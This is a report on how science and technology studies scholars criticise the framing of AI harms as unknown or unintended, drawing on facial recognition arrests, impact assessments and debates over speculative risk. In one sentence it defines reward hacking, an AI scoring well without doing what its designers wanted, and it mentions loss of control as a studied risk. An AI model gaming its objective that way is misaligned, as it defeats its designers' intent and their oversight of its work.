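# Science and technology studies critiques of the "unknown impacts" framing of AI risk

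## What the dispute is about

People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often describe its effects on society as mainly unknown, unforeseeable or still to come. Many scholars in science and technology studies (STS) object to this description. STS examines how social, political and economic processes make science and technology, and how these in turn shape society. The objectors argue that much of the damage from AI is already on record, that identifiable people decide how to use it and profit from doing so, and that talk of the unknown makes both facts easy to overlook. Other STS scholars think that ignorance deserves more attention than it gets. Researchers who study how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe respond that some of the gravest risks really are uncertain, and that waiting for certainty could be a serious mistake.

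*Towards a framework for understanding societal and ethical implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Benjamins and Salazar García, 2020) contains an example of this framing. It sorts the challenges of AI into seven groups and calls the third "Unknown consequences of AI". The passage on this group consists mostly of questions about work and public money. If AI takes over boring, repetitive or dangerous tasks on a massive scale, "maybe many jobs might disappear". Income tax would then fall while the cost of benefits rose. Benjamins and Salazar García ask who would pay for pensions, and whether there should be a robot tax or a basic income for everyone. The passage doesn't mention employers, although they will decide whom to replace. In a table later in the paper, however, Benjamins and Salazar García recommend that companies retrain their staff and that governments adapt schooling and study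 the effects of a basic income.

### Three forms of the framing

"Unknown impacts" is a loose description of this way of talking about AI risk, not an established term. It covers three claims that call for different evidence. Benjamins and Salazar García's paper contains all three.

The passage on jobs claims that it is *too early to judge* because AI is new, its effects are still unfolding, and nobody can say what they will be. The same idea appears in writing about AI policy. Budish (2021), in *AI's Risky Business*, cited a count of more than 160 sets of AI governance principles by April 2020 and described them as written from "behind a veil of ignorance" about how the technology would develop in practice. The paper argues for judging risk through open political discussion, because precise figures would give false comfort, and does not conclude that governments should wait. Good evidence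 about AI's actual effects counts directly against the claim that it is too early to judge.

A second claim is that the harms are *unintended*. Under "Non-desired side effects", Benjamins and Salazar García list loan decisions that depend on race or religion, training data that does not represent the people a system will judge, and loss of privacy. They treat these harms as known, so further documentation would not undermine their claim that nobody intended them. People can foresee a harm without intending it, though "unintended" is easily misread as "unanticipated". For example, a police force can expect its face recognition software to produce some false matches, want none of them, and buy the software anyway.

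Another kind of unknown is *future catastrophes of uncertain probability*, where no one knows whether an unprecedented event will happen or how bad it would be. At the end of their paper, Benjamins and Salazar García mention the Singularity, the point at which AI would lead to machines smarter than humans. They call it the probable "final deadline" for solving the seven challenges, and add that it may never arrive.

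Readers need to know which of these claims the critics are disputing. Research measuring what AI has already done to hiring or policing answers the claim that it is too early to judge. It provides little evidence about the probability of a future catastrophe, and none about what the systems' builders intended.

### Science and technology studies

*What is STS?*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, traces the field to the interwar years and the start of the Cold War, when historians, sociologists and some scientists became interested in how scientific knowledge, technology and society affect one another. Its best-known early work was Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which helped establish the view that scientific facts come out of investigations shaped by social conditions. Two streams of work have since merged. In one, scholars study how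 science gets done, including what makes a fact credible and how a new discipline forms. In the other, they ask who should take part in decisions about technology, and how societies should measure risks and set safety standards. The Harvard program describes this second stream as concerned with the "impacts and control" of science and technology, so the word "impact", which some STS scholars now attack, has a long history in their own field.

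A case from before AI illustrates the approach. After the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria in northern England, and British officials told sheep farmers that a ban on moving and selling their animals would last about three weeks. The restrictions lasted for years on many farms. Scientists had based the forecast on how caesium behaves in clay soils, but in the acid, peaty soils of the hills, grass could still take it up and pass it to the sheep. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that they knew a great deal about their land and flocks that the experts had never asked about. The apparent gap in scientific knowledge was partly due to officials not counting what the farmers knew.

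In the dispute over AI, scholars who study the control of technology ask who chose to deploy a system and who answers for the results. Those who study how facts become credible now examine AI risk researchers themselves, and ask how that community forms its beliefs about the future.

### AI risk research

AI risk researchers, many of whom call their field AI safety, study how advanced AI could cause very large-scale damage, including through a loss of human control. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace the field to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI far more capable than humans could lead to human extinction. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned such worries into an engineering agenda. One of its five problems is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score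 well without doing what its designers wanted. Roytburg and Miller also note the strong influence on the field of effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with the resources available.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives the fullest official case for studying harms that may never happen. It centres on an "evidence dilemma", which arises because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may lock in ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The gravest case is loss of control, which the report defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Researchers cannot observe such an event in advance, so they rely on modelling,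 laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

The report concentrates on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. Some of these are already causing documented harm, including fraud, sexual images made without consent, and cyberattacks. According to a footnote, the scope is narrower than in the 2025 edition, which also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The report explains that other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, assess those broader concerns, and that the dilemma is most acute where risks are least understood. An STS critic could accept all of this and still point out that selecting topics for their uncertainty leaves out better documented harms.

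In this field, *catastrophic risk* usually means the risk of very large-scale damage, and *existential risk* is the part of it that threatens human extinction or permanent ruin. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that people concerned with social harms also use "existential" for threats to the existence of particular individuals or communities.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, brought existential risk from AI to a wide public. Its single sentence states that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like work to prevent nuclear war and pandemics, but gives no probability and does not explain how extinction would come about. A short preamble explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the organisers wanted to publicise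 how many experts shared that concern. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic). Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben also signed. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories on the day of release. Meta's leaders had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which also called it "crucial" to address the harms that people around the world already felt, a point the statement itself does not include.

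*Present harms* are damage from AI systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance, wrongful arrest and exploited labour. In *There is a blind spot in AI research*, Crawford and Calo (2016) cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that US judges used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. The software was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as it was to wrongly flag white defendants.

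### From 2016 to 2026

The dispute predates the chatbots that made it famous. In October 2016 Crawford and Calo, a researcher at Microsoft and a legal scholar, warned in the journal *Nature* that fears about future AI were drawing researchers away from the systems already used in hospitals and courtrooms. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Gebru, Bender and colleagues. Within days they replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) that the letter dwelt on "hypothetical risks" and ignored the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media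 and the concentration of power. The extinction statement followed two months later. AI has changed a great deal since. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put weekly users of the leading systems at 700 million or more, and found that AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. By December 2026 agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The evidence on risks was still uneven. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), published in November, called the evidence on cyberattacks and fraud strong, while the evidence on catastrophic risk came mainly from tests of what AI systems can do and from expert assessments, with some actual harms starting to emerge.

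### Who the critics are, and two rough labels

Many of the best-known critics in this dispute do not work in STS, but they belong in this report because they use arguments that STS scholars developed. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* identifies Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, who replied to the pause letter, as linguists, and their co-writer Timnit Gebru as a computer scientist. Others are lawyers or campaigners. When Gebru and colleagues reject the idea that society must "adapt" to a predetermined technological future, they reject technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic, which STS scholars have opposed for decades. Crawford and Calo named STS among the disciplines that an adequate study of AI would need.

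Journalists and researchers usually sort the participants into "AI ethics", for people concerned with present harms, and "AI safety", for those concerned with catastrophe. STS is one of the roots of AI ethics, alongside critical theory and research on biased algorithms. Bristow and colleagues explain why both labels mislead. What we owe future generations is also an ethical question, and biased policing affects the safety of the people police stop. The alternatives "near-term" and "long-term" mislead too, because discrimination will not disappear soon and loss of control over AI might happen soon. Bristow and colleagues also identify many more than two groups, including open-source developers, regulators and people who want AI development to speed up.

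The division is still real, at least in who works with whom. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on ethics or safety from twelve computing conferences between 2020 and 2025, and classified each by whether its keywords came from a list of safety terms, a list of ethics terms or both. Only 9.5% of the papers had keywords from both, and 83.1% of collaborations joined researchers in the same category. Individual researchers are harder to classify, since 51% of those with at least two papers in the collection had used terms from both lists. The sample is also weak evidence about STS scholars, because it contains only computing conferences and they mostly publish elsewhere.

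Bristow and colleagues suspect that much of the dispute is about how likely AI systems are to escape human control. People who think the chance is negligible see money and attention going to a fantasy, while people who think it is substantial see critics ignoring the largest danger. Even if everyone agreed on the chance, they would still disagree about whether words such as "impact" and "unintended" hide choices that somebody made and should answer for. They would also disagree about how AI risk researchers make events that have never happened credible to one another and to governments, and whether that is any different from what other scientists do. Other open questions are whether STS scholars should themselves pay more attention to what nobody knows, and whether one programme of research and law can deal with both present harms and catastrophic risks.

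The sides disagree most sharply on two further questions, both factual. One is whether warnings of catastrophe divert public concern, funding and legislation from present harms, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. The other is whether catastrophic risk from AI, which critics called hypothetical in 2023, is still speculative at the end of 2026.

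## How the words "impact" and "unintended" hide choices and responsibility

People who discuss the "impact" of AI often picture a finished technology hitting society from outside. Berman, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation*, remark in a footnote that the word suggests "immediacy and collisions". They think "outcomes" may be better, because it makes people think about slower and less direct effects. STS scholars had already objected that this picture leaves out everyone who decided what the technology would be.

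### Technological determinism and social shaping

The picture rests on technological determinism. MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in their *Introductory essay* to a collection on the social shaping of technology, separate two ideas within it. One is a theory of society, in which new technology causes social change. The other is a theory of technology, in which inventions follow from science or earlier inventions, regardless of what anyone wants.

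MacKenzie and Wajcman find some truth in the theory that technological change causes social change. The historian Lynn White traced feudalism to the stirrup, which kept a rider in the saddle while he lunged with a spear. Fighting this way required armour, warhorses and extensive training, and White argued that societies had to reorganise to support an elite of mounted warriors. That may be true of the Franks, but the stirrup had no such effect in England before the Norman Conquest. MacKenzie and Wajcman conclude that technology matters but is only one cause among several. Among the Franks, another was the decline of trade, which left land as the only reliable source of wealth.

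They reject the theory of technology more firmly. In the 1985 edition of the collection, quoted by Pittinsky (2019) in *The Social Shaping of Technology (SST)*, they had already observed that social scientists concentrated on the "effects" and "impact" of technology and neglected the prior question of what shaped it. The subtitle of that edition, *How the Refrigerator Got Its Hum*, comes from a study by the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan. American households of the 1920s could have had gas refrigerators, which had no motor and made almost no noise, but General Electric and other large companies put far more money into developing and advertising the electric kind, which hums. Someone who studied only the refrigerator's impact on the home would miss this competition between gas and electric designs.

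MacKenzie and Wajcman worry that determinism makes people passive. If technology changes on its own, people can only discuss how to adapt to it, and what to build is no longer a political question. The passage on jobs by Benjamins and Salazar García follows this pattern by leaving out employers.

A steady technical trend does not refute the social-shaping view. Chips improved at a regular pace for decades partly because manufacturers planned and spent to keep up with Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of components on a chip doubles every year or two. But supporters of the view can understate one of its limits. If a company declines to build something, a rival may build it instead. People still make the choices, but no one person controls the result, and it becomes harder to say who is responsible for it.

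### Treating "AI" as one thing

Asking about the impact of AI assumes that AI is a thing that can have one. In *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2023) thinks this assumption gets too little scrutiny and asks how it came to seem obvious even to people who disagree about everything else to do with AI. In passages that the education writer Stephen Downes quotes, she defines "AI" as a label for the currently dominant techniques for extracting statistical correlations from large datasets. She argues that the label works through a "strategic vagueness" that suits the people promoting it. Journalists, policy makers and the public are unsure what it refers to and assume that somebody else knows. Public controversy does not challenge the belief that AI is a single thing, because people on both sides of an argument over whether AI is dangerous share it.

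Emily Bender (2026) similarly objects to lumping together programs that play Go, translate, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of faces and generate text, a habit she calls part of the marketing pitch. The practical danger is that people who see one program succeed will trust another that does a different task. Success at reading X-rays is no evidence that a different program can pick a burglar out of a database of driving licences.

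This objection is weaker than it was, because general-purpose models now translate, transcribe, write code and interpret images within a single system, and one name is accurate enough for them. It still holds for the many specialised systems that share little with these models beyond the label, including most of the face recognition software that police use.

### How institutions construct an "impact"

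Governments and companies that want to control automated systems often propose impact assessments, modelled on the environmental studies done before a new road or pipeline is built. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue that institutions construct impacts, rather than discover them, when they decide what to measure, who must report it and who can demand changes. "Constructed" here means that an impact is a stand-in for harm, and may be a poor one, not that it is unreal.

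Water pollution shows how a measured impact can differ from the harm people experience. An assessor estimates how much of a pollutant a river will contain with and without the project, and reports the difference as the impact. People who live by the river experience harms such as illness, inedible crops or the loss of a place they enjoyed. Connecting the two requires a chemist who knows how the toxin moves through groundwater, a clinician who knows what it does to the body, and perhaps a psychologist who knows how exposed children learn. An assessment that covers only the chemistry can look thorough and still miss the harm. Metcalf and colleagues mention that regulators once set limits for lead exposure that researchers later found were high enough to damage children's thinking and behaviour.

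Their most troubling example is a 2018 assessment of Facebook's effects on human rights in Myanmar, which the company worked on with a consulting firm, Business for Social Responsibility. Critics had accused Facebook of playing a key role in a conflict that drove some 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh, and the United Nations human rights chief strongly suspected acts of genocide. The assessment followed the official guidelines. It listed an "actual impact" on the right to security, for example, because Facebook might fail to identify and remove accounts that spread hate speech or incited violence. It did not mention the refugee crisis. It used the word "genocide" twice, once about Facebook's removal of military officials from the platform and once about the help Facebook could give victims.

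Metcalf and colleagues credit the assessment, along with public pressure, with getting Facebook to remove more accounts linked to the military, including that of its commander-in-chief. But in their view the process lacked a "forum", a separate body that could judge what the company reported and order changes. Facebook decided for itself which findings to act on. When companies judge themselves, they may also come to define what counts as an impact, and eventually what it means to comply with the law.

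The same gap exists for algorithms. Computer scientists can measure precisely how much more often a system errs for one group than for another. Metcalf and colleagues point out that these figures are a poor guide to how an error affects a person, and that the people harmed most tend to have the least say in what gets measured.

The word "impact" can also help people who have been harmed. In American discrimination law, "disparate impact" means that a practice falls more heavily on a protected group. A worker who proves it need not show that the employer meant to discriminate, although the employer can reply that the business needs the practice. The word makes it easier to hold someone responsible here because the law imposes a duty and courts can enforce it. The example supports the point about forums more than the point about language.

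Berman and colleagues extend the argument to taxonomies, the classified lists of harms that developers use when they test generative AI. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, produced one such list for algorithms in general. They reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and arrived at five groups:

- representational harms, such as demeaning portrayals of a group
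- allocative harms, such as unfair access to loans or jobs
- quality-of-service harms, where a system works worse for some people
- interpersonal harms, such as harassment
- harms to society as a whole

Researchers have drawn up separate taxonomies of harms for language models, image generators and speech generators. Berman and colleagues ask readers to imagine taxonomies for different social settings instead. They argue that organising harms by technology makes the technology look like the main cause and its developers look like the natural judges of what to fix. It also encourages developers to trade one kind of harm against another when no common measure exists. For example, a company may see that its model performs badly in an Indigenous language and set out to collect more recordings. But some Māori and Australian Aboriginal communities care more about keeping control of their cultural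 knowledge and passing it on to their children. The company would then be improving performance by weakening that control, which developers have no right to give away.

Shelby and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, had anticipated part of this criticism. They warned that any classification draws attention to some issues over others, and they described harm as the combined product of technology and social power. Berman and colleagues accept that taxonomies can be useful to people overseeing AI. They want communities or governments to lead that oversight and to monitor systems in use, because they think effects depend too much on context to predict reliably. They leave the practical details to others, who will still need some list of what to watch for.

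### How "unintended" replaced "unanticipated"

In *Unintended by Design*, Parvin and Pollock (2020) begin their case against the phrase "unintended consequences" with a coffee shop conversation between a feminist scholar and a colleague who is enthusiastic about smart cities, which use networks of sensors to manage services such as traffic. The conversation is a composite of several they had over the years, so it illustrates a habit but cannot show how common the habit is. The colleague's favourite example is a control centre that saves lives by clearing the road for ambulances.

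She raises several concerns. The sensors make mass surveillance possible. A central system is easier to bring down, whether by hacking or by a breakdown. People have to mine the minerals for the sensors and dispose of the sensors after use. A patient who reaches the hospital sooner may still wait for hours there, so the city might do more good by making ordinary healthcare easier to get.

"Sure. There are always unintended consequences," he says. When she presses him, he replies that the first phase of the project will gather data on these issues, that deciding what to do is a matter for policy, that other cities are already ahead, and that hospitals have a separate budget. He means well, but by calling everything she described "unintended consequences," he treats it as something that requires nothing of him.

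Parvin and Pollock trace the phrase to the sociologist Robert Merton, who worded it slightly differently in the title of his 1936 paper, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". Merton asked why people fail to foresee the results of their actions and, in Parvin and Pollock's summary, found three obstacles. People may be ignorant, because the situation is too complex or because they do not know what they ought to find out. They may make an error, such as assuming that what worked before will work again. Or they may want the immediate result so badly that they do not consider any others, as when the smart-city enthusiast thinks only of the ambulance. Merton called this third obstacle "the imperious immediacy of interest".

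All three are obstacles to *foresight*. The policy scholar Frank de Zwart showed in 2015 that later writers, following a confusion already present in Merton's own work, gradually replaced "unanticipated" with "unintended" as though the words meant the same thing. The change hides effects that people foresee, do not want, and accept anyway. De Zwart argued that this change suits academics too. A researcher who assumes that policy makers did not know about a harm can write a paper revealing it. Explaining why they went ahead despite knowing about it is harder, and Parvin and Pollock think it matters much more.

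Any effect falls into one of four categories, depending on whether somebody intended it and whether somebody foresaw it. Parvin and Pollock do not set out these categories, but most of their examples fit them easily.

| | Anticipated | Not anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | Ambulances get through traffic faster; congestion falls. | Almost empty, because people who aim at a result already have it in mind. |
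| **Not intended** | Mass surveillance; failures that spread across a whole city; mining and waste from sensors; patients who still wait at the hospital. | Nothing in the coffee-shop conversation. An example from elsewhere is the damage that refrigerator gases did to the ozone layer. |

Everything the scholar mentions belongs in the lower left box, while the phrase "unintended consequences" suggests the lower right. Parvin and Pollock also notice that promoters are quick to take credit for unplanned benefits, which would move those benefits into the top row after the fact.

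Some of Parvin and Pollock's other examples are harder to place in the table. They wrote early in the Covid-19 pandemic and mention women and children locked down with their abusers. Where this example belongs depends on what a given government had considered when it told people to stay at home. The table only works for a particular person at a particular date. Parvin and Pollock could be more careful about this, since they sometimes write of harms that people did anticipate and sometimes of harms that people could have anticipated. Someone who knew of a harm and went ahead accepted it, while someone who never asked was careless, which is a different and often smaller fault.

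Parvin and Pollock explain the phrase's appeal by building on the philosopher Donna Haraway's "god trick", in which people who claim to be objective speak as if they saw everything from nowhere in particular. They add a companion, the "angel trick". An angel follows God's orders and has charge of one small domain. People who use the trick admit that problems exist elsewhere but say they have no power or expertise to deal with them. For example, someone might say that their job is traffic, that hospitals are somebody else's, and that the rest is for policy makers. Parvin and Pollock call this "a strategic absolution that looks a lot like modesty", and it works whether the speaker is devious or sincere.

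They concede that critics who call a harm unintended can get people to listen without accusing anybody, and that this is sometimes the only way to discuss the harm. Metcalf and colleagues, who share many of their concerns, still called the harms of algorithms "unintended consequences" a year later.

### When not knowing is useful

The sociologist Linsey McGoey studies how organisations benefit from not knowing about harms. *The logic of strategic ignorance* (McGoey, 2012) examines the US Food and Drug Administration's licensing of Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure. Doctors, regulators and the manufacturer often competed to show that they had known the least about a drug's safety and efficacy, because knowing less made them less accountable. *How to study strategic ignorance in organizations* quotes McGoey's definition of strategic ignorance, which includes "deliberate insulation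 from unsettling information" and the use of unknowns to deny liability after a disaster. In an interview with McGoey, *New Humanist* raised a more familiar case, the British phone-hacking scandal of 2011. Rupert Murdoch, whose company owned the newspaper at the centre of the scandal, said that he had known nothing about the crimes.

Organisations can also keep ignoring a problem after people have told them about it. *Juggling ambiguity in sustained ignoring work* (Essén and Alvesson, 2026) studies a university where warnings were persistently dismissed.

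Knowledge may also be missing because nobody paid for the research. STS scholars call this "undone science". *Symposium: Risk, innovation and ignorance production in the field of reproductive biomedicine* describes it as research, usually into the risks of a technology, that social movements or civil society groups want but find nobody has done or properly funded. Industry has often paid for a much larger body of work on the same product's safety and benefits. This can happen without anyone hiding anything, simply because funders are interested in other questions.

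Both ideas apply directly to the claim that AI's effects are unknown, and raise the question of who could have found out and what they would have had to give up to do so. They are also easy to abuse. Research may be missing because it is expensive, or because nobody thought of it, and a critic who treats every gap as strategic has a theory that no evidence could contradict. McGoey could cite what the parties in the Ketek case said and did as evidence. Other STS scholars, among them Brian Wynne, Andy Stirling and Sheila Jasanoff, use "ignorance" without implying blame.

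### Facial recognition from 2012 to 2026

Police use of face recognition software allows a fairly exact comparison of what people knew with what they did. In 2012, Brendan Klare and colleagues, one of them from the FBI, tested six algorithms and found them less accurate for women, black people and young adults.

The finding reached the public in February 2018 with *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested commercial gender-classification software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but was never above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A year later Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji tested the three companies' products again, along with those of two companies that were not in the first study. Publishing the errors had put pressure on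 the companies to fix them, and Metcalf and colleagues report that the previously audited products were now significantly less biased than the others.

Amazon, one of the newcomers, had an error rate of about 31% for darker-skinned women. It objected that guessing gender is a different task from matching a face to a photograph on file, that the researchers had used an old version of its software, and that it advised police to accept only matches with a confidence score of 99%. The first point was correct, but it left open the question of police use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) answered much of that question in December 2019, when it tested 189 algorithms on matching faces. Many of them produced false matches for black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as for white faces, although the differences were small or undetectable in some of the most accurate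 ones.

On 9 January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a black man, in front of his wife and daughters on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. The Michigan State Police had compared a blurred image from the shop's security camera with a database that included driving licence photographs, and the software had wrongly suggested Williams as a match. The *New York Times*, which first reported the case that June, said the match came with a warning in capital letters that it was only an investigative lead, not probable cause for an arrest. DataWorks Plus, which supplied the system, told the newspaper that it did not formally measure the accuracy or bias of the algorithms it bought from other firms.

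Detroit's police chief, James Craig, said at a public meeting that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers relied on it alone. He blamed the arrest on sloppy detective work, while the sellers said police should treat a match as a lead. Both explanations were plausible, but together they amount to several parties performing the angel trick at once. The supplier answered for the software, the state police for the search and the detectives for the arrest, but nobody answered for the combined result.

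In the same month IBM left the general-purpose face recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the software to American police forces, but specialist suppliers continued to. In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. The city settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 and agreed that its officers would no longer make an arrest based on a face recognition match alone. By January 2025 the *Washington Post* had found at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false match. The true number could be much higher, because most police forces do not have to disclose when they have used the software, so a full count is a good candidate for undone science.

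British police offer a clearer example of a harm that people foresaw and accepted. In December 2025 the *Guardian* and Liberty Investigates reported on the facial recognition software that forces use to search the national police database. A review had found in 2024 that it was more likely to suggest wrong matches for black people and women. Police leaders ordered forces to require a closer resemblance before the software suggested a match, which reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and within about a month the leaders reversed the order. Later tests by the National Physical Laboratory found that at one setting the software produced false matches in 5.5% of searches for black people and 0.04% for white people. The government said it had bought a replacement algorithm without significant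 bias and would begin trials in 2026.

Use of the technology has still grown. In January 2026 the British government announced that it would raise the number of police vans with live face recognition in England and Wales from 10 to 50. Supporters can point to the Metropolitan Police in London, which credited its live cameras with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, against 10 false alerts, eight of them for black people. Someone might reasonably decide that the arrests justify the harm. Parvin and Pollock's complaint applies when officials call the harm unintended and so avoid having to defend their decision to accept it.

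### How much could anyone have foreseen?

Some harms take everyone by surprise. Around 1930, refrigerator makers adopted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) because the gases they replaced were poisonous and sometimes killed people. Nobody then had reason to suspect that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, and scientists did not propose the mechanism until 1974. It would be absurd to blame the engineers of 1930, but manufacturers who disputed the evidence into the 1980s can be blamed, because by then the harm was no longer unforeseen.

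Hindsight makes it hard to judge these cases fairly. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war and estimate how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those who had learned the actual outcome rated it as more likely than those who had not, even when he told them to answer as if they did not know it. Anyone who now reads about Williams's arrest and thinks it was bound to happen may be making the same error.

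When the Michigan State Police ran the search in March 2019, they could have read the 2012 study and *Gender Shades*, but NIST's tests, which covered algorithms from the firms that supplied DataWorks, were still nine months away. The evidence therefore shows that officials knew the system could point to the wrong person, because they had printed a warning about it on the page, but not that they knew their own system was racially biased.

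The warning from the scholar in the coffee shop is also less than a forecast, because it names several things that could go wrong without estimating how likely or how bad any of them would be. A person who lists enough dangers will eventually be right about one. Some warnings from STS scholars have not come true. In an essay that MacKenzie and Wajcman chose to open their collection, the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that an energy supply based on plutonium might require so much surveillance against theft that it would erode civil liberties. MacKenzie and Wajcman admit that nothing like this had happened by 1999, when countries recycled relatively little spent fuel. They add that predictions about a technology's wider effects are often wrong, but they do not see this as a reason to stop making them.

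A warning may also fail to come true because people acted on it. In a 1936 paper, Merton described how a public prediction can change what people do and so defeat itself. The improvements companies made to their software after *Gender Shades* are a small example. The record of past warnings is therefore hard to judge, since the most effective ones may look mistaken afterwards.

STS scholars disagree about how much anyone can foresee. Parvin and Pollock call the harms of smart cities "perfectly foreseeable", while Berman and colleagues consider the effects of generative AI indeterminate. The two positions can be reconciled, because people can often foresee a type of harm well enough to guard against it even when they cannot say who will be harmed or when. Nobody could have predicted that the software would pick out Williams in particular, but it was almost certain to pick out an innocent person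 sometimes. This was enough to justify a rule against arrests on a match alone, which Detroit adopted four years after his arrest.

The same reasoning applies to the people who build the most advanced AI. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Nobody supposes they intend such an outcome, but if their systems ever cause a catastrophe, they will not be able to call it unanticipated.

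## The argument that talk of future AI diverts attention from present AI

In 2016, Crawford and Calo warned that fears about future AI distract researchers, an argument with older roots in STS. In the 2000s, scholars made a similar complaint about ubiquitous computing and nanotechnology, two fields full of grand predictions. These scholars mostly criticised optimists, and critics only later turned the argument on people who expect a catastrophe.

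### A future that is always about to arrive

Ubiquitous computing is the project of building small computers into ordinary surroundings. The computer scientist Mark Weiser set out the vision in a 1991 article about the computer of the twenty-first century. The anthropologist Genevieve Bell and the computer scientist Paul Dourish observed that researchers well into that century still described Weiser's future as about to arrive. They called this the "proximate future" and found it in 47% of the 108 papers that the Ubicomp conference published between 2001 and 2004.

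They thought that focusing on the next few years was harmful because researchers took little interest in how people were already using computers and could treat awkward problems as implementation details for somebody else to fix later.

Bell and Dourish argued that ubiquitous computing had already arrived in places such as Singapore, though not in the form Weiser had envisioned. More than nine in ten people in Singapore had a mobile phone by the end of 2004, and drivers had paid tolls electronically since 1998. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, the government helped to set up online shrines so that families could honour their ancestors without crowding into cemeteries. People interested in how pervasive computing affects privacy or family life could already have studied it there.

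These critiques did not accuse anyone of dishonesty. In *Divining a Digital Future*, Dourish and Bell call the field's vision a myth, by which they mean a story that inspires people's work, whether or not it is true.

### When "if" becomes "then"

Nordmann (2007), a philosopher and historian of science, criticised ethicists more sharply in *If and Then*. Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, had set off debates about mind-reading machines and the end of ageing. Nordmann thought many of these debates relied on a rhetorical trick. A writer uses an "if" to introduce a technology that may never exist, then makes it seem to be on its way by using a "then" to demand immediate attention.

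Nordmann accepts, for example, that if people could ever defeat ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the shortened version, which drops the "if", anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality reasonably soon is already complicit in murder, and a remote possibility creates a duty to support the research.

He argued that ethical concern is scarce and that ethicists were wasting it. While they debated mind-reading machines, doctors were already using deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes relieve tremors or severe depression and can also change a patient's mood.

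One of Nordmann's examples was a 2006 argument about AI by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom wrote that it was at least as unwarranted to assume that AI was impossible, or thousands of years away, as to assume the opposite, and that it was therefore important to consider that intelligent machines might exist within 50 years. Nordmann objected that Bostrom was treating a lack of certainty as evidence and leaving sceptics to prove him wrong. He contrasted this with global warming, where people first asked for evidence that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water.

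The contrast is a good one, but Nordmann's sense of what was incredible was not always reliable. He criticised the draft minutes of a workshop on implants that let paralysed patients spell out words on a screen. The implants' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, and according to the minutes, they might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020 at this rate. Nordmann replied that no trend led from controlling a device by concentration to communicating thoughts. He was right about communicating thoughts, but in 2023 teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco reported implants that turned a paralysed person's attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the pace of conversation.

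The philosopher Rebecca Roache anticipated much of the later dispute over AI in her 2008 reply to Nordmann. She called the issue of speculation a red herring. She argued that ethicists who avoided speculation would leave scientific progress without guidance and have to give up some of their most important projects. In her view, they should concentrate on whatever is most valuable, whether it is current, likely or neither. She also pointed out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough, an argument AI risk researchers later made about extinction.

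Nordmann and the science and technology policy scholar Rip (2009) answered in *Mind the gap revisited* that ethicists who spend time preparing for distant outcomes, such as mind-reading, have less time for technologies such as the remote monitoring of patients, which was likely to change how people deal with doctors and hospitals. Nordmann and Rip also complained that hardly anyone had a reason to check predictions about nanotechnology or to hold people to account for them. They asked for open discussion of the quality of promises.

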